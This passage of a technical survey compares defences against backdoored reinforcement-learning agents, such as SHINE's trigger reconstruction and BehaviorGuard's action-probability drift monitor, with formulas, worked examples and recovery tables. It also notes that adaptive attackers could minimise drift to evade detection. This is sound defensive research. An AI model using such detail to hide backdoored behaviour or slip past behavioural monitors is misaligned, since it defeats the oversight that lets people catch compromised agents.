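SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2024, identifies which parts of the observations cause the agent's failures, reconstructs the trigger from them and retrains the agent to ignore it. The defender needs the agent's weights but no clean data. Evidence on how well it works is mixed. In the *BehaviorGuard* comparison, it raised the Breakout return with the trigger from 33 to 571, more than the untreated agent earned without the trigger. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published Atari results, although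 they used the official code and exchanged emails with SHINE's first author.

*BehaviorGuard* reports that SHINE has difficulty when the trigger is an opponent's moves, but the paper's own figures show SHINE only slightly behind BehaviorGuard. In the game where one player blocks the other, the backdoored agent won 18.3% of triggered matches without a defence, 47.2% with SHINE and 47.8% with BehaviorGuard. The gap was clearest in the four-legged race, at 45.2% with SHINE and 49.7% with BehaviorGuard.

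### Watching for a change in behaviour

BehaviorGuard, the newest of these defences, doesn't look for the trigger at all. It compares the probabilities that an agent gives to its actions with those in clean runs. The drift score at step t is

½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

where pₖ is the present probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose an agent has three actions with average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 give a score of 0.75. If a trigger changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 28.

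To decide whether a single agent is backdoored, the program combines the agent's average drift with the share of its steps that have rare scores. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than in 95% of clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 triggers a false alarm. Two-player games need a different rule because clean players' scores vary widely there, and a backdoored player's scores can instead be unusually uniform.

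After five consecutive steps with high drift, the program starts to replace the agent's action half the time. It substitutes the most common action at the same step number in clean runs, whatever the current situation. In Breakout, the agent's return with the trigger rose from 33 to 518, though the method seems crude for such a game. The delay would be a problem on the lava grid, where one wrong step can end the episode before the program acts.

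The next table shows how much of the lost performance each defence restored, where 1 means full recovery. BIRD is an earlier method that also reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the agent.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, average | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Attack that keeps rewards in the normal range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Patch that visits the four corners in turn | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
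| Ordered moves by agents in a team game | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes for 1,000 test episodes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE. It depends on clean runs that resemble present conditions, so new opponents or an updated policy may require new runs. If the clean runs come from the backdoored agent itself, any constant bias in its behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

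### Which triggers the agent defences have faced

The defences for agents differ both in what they require and in how well they work. In the table, "legal moves" means that the trigger consisted of actions the game allows.

| Defence | What the defender needs | In-distribution triggers | Sequential triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe subspace | Clean observations | Failed on the missing tile | Can't remove a sequence of normal observations |
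| Neuron monitoring | Access to the neurons, 10,000 clean episodes | Detected 92% of episodes with a lava cross | Not tested |
| PolicyCleanse | Simulator with rewards; weights for removal | Legal moves only | Yes, if the agent fails soon afterwards |
| Plan2Cleanse | Fast simulator with rewards | Legal moves only | Yes, but can miss rare ones |
| SHINE | Weights and retraining | Legal moves | Partly |
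| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities from clean runs | Legal moves | Yes, in the tests so far |

None of these tests covers triggers that are everyday objects, such as the knife on the kitchen counter, or effects that begin long after the trigger disappears. PolicyCleanse would miss an effect that began after the 50-step wait.

Attackers who know about a defence can adapt to it, and about 58% of the papers covered in *SoK* considered such attackers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyCleanse is sensitive to adaptive attacks, but they consider these attacks impractical because adapting would make the backdoor weaker and easier to notice. *BehaviorGuard* leaves for future work the case of attackers who deliberately minimise drift.
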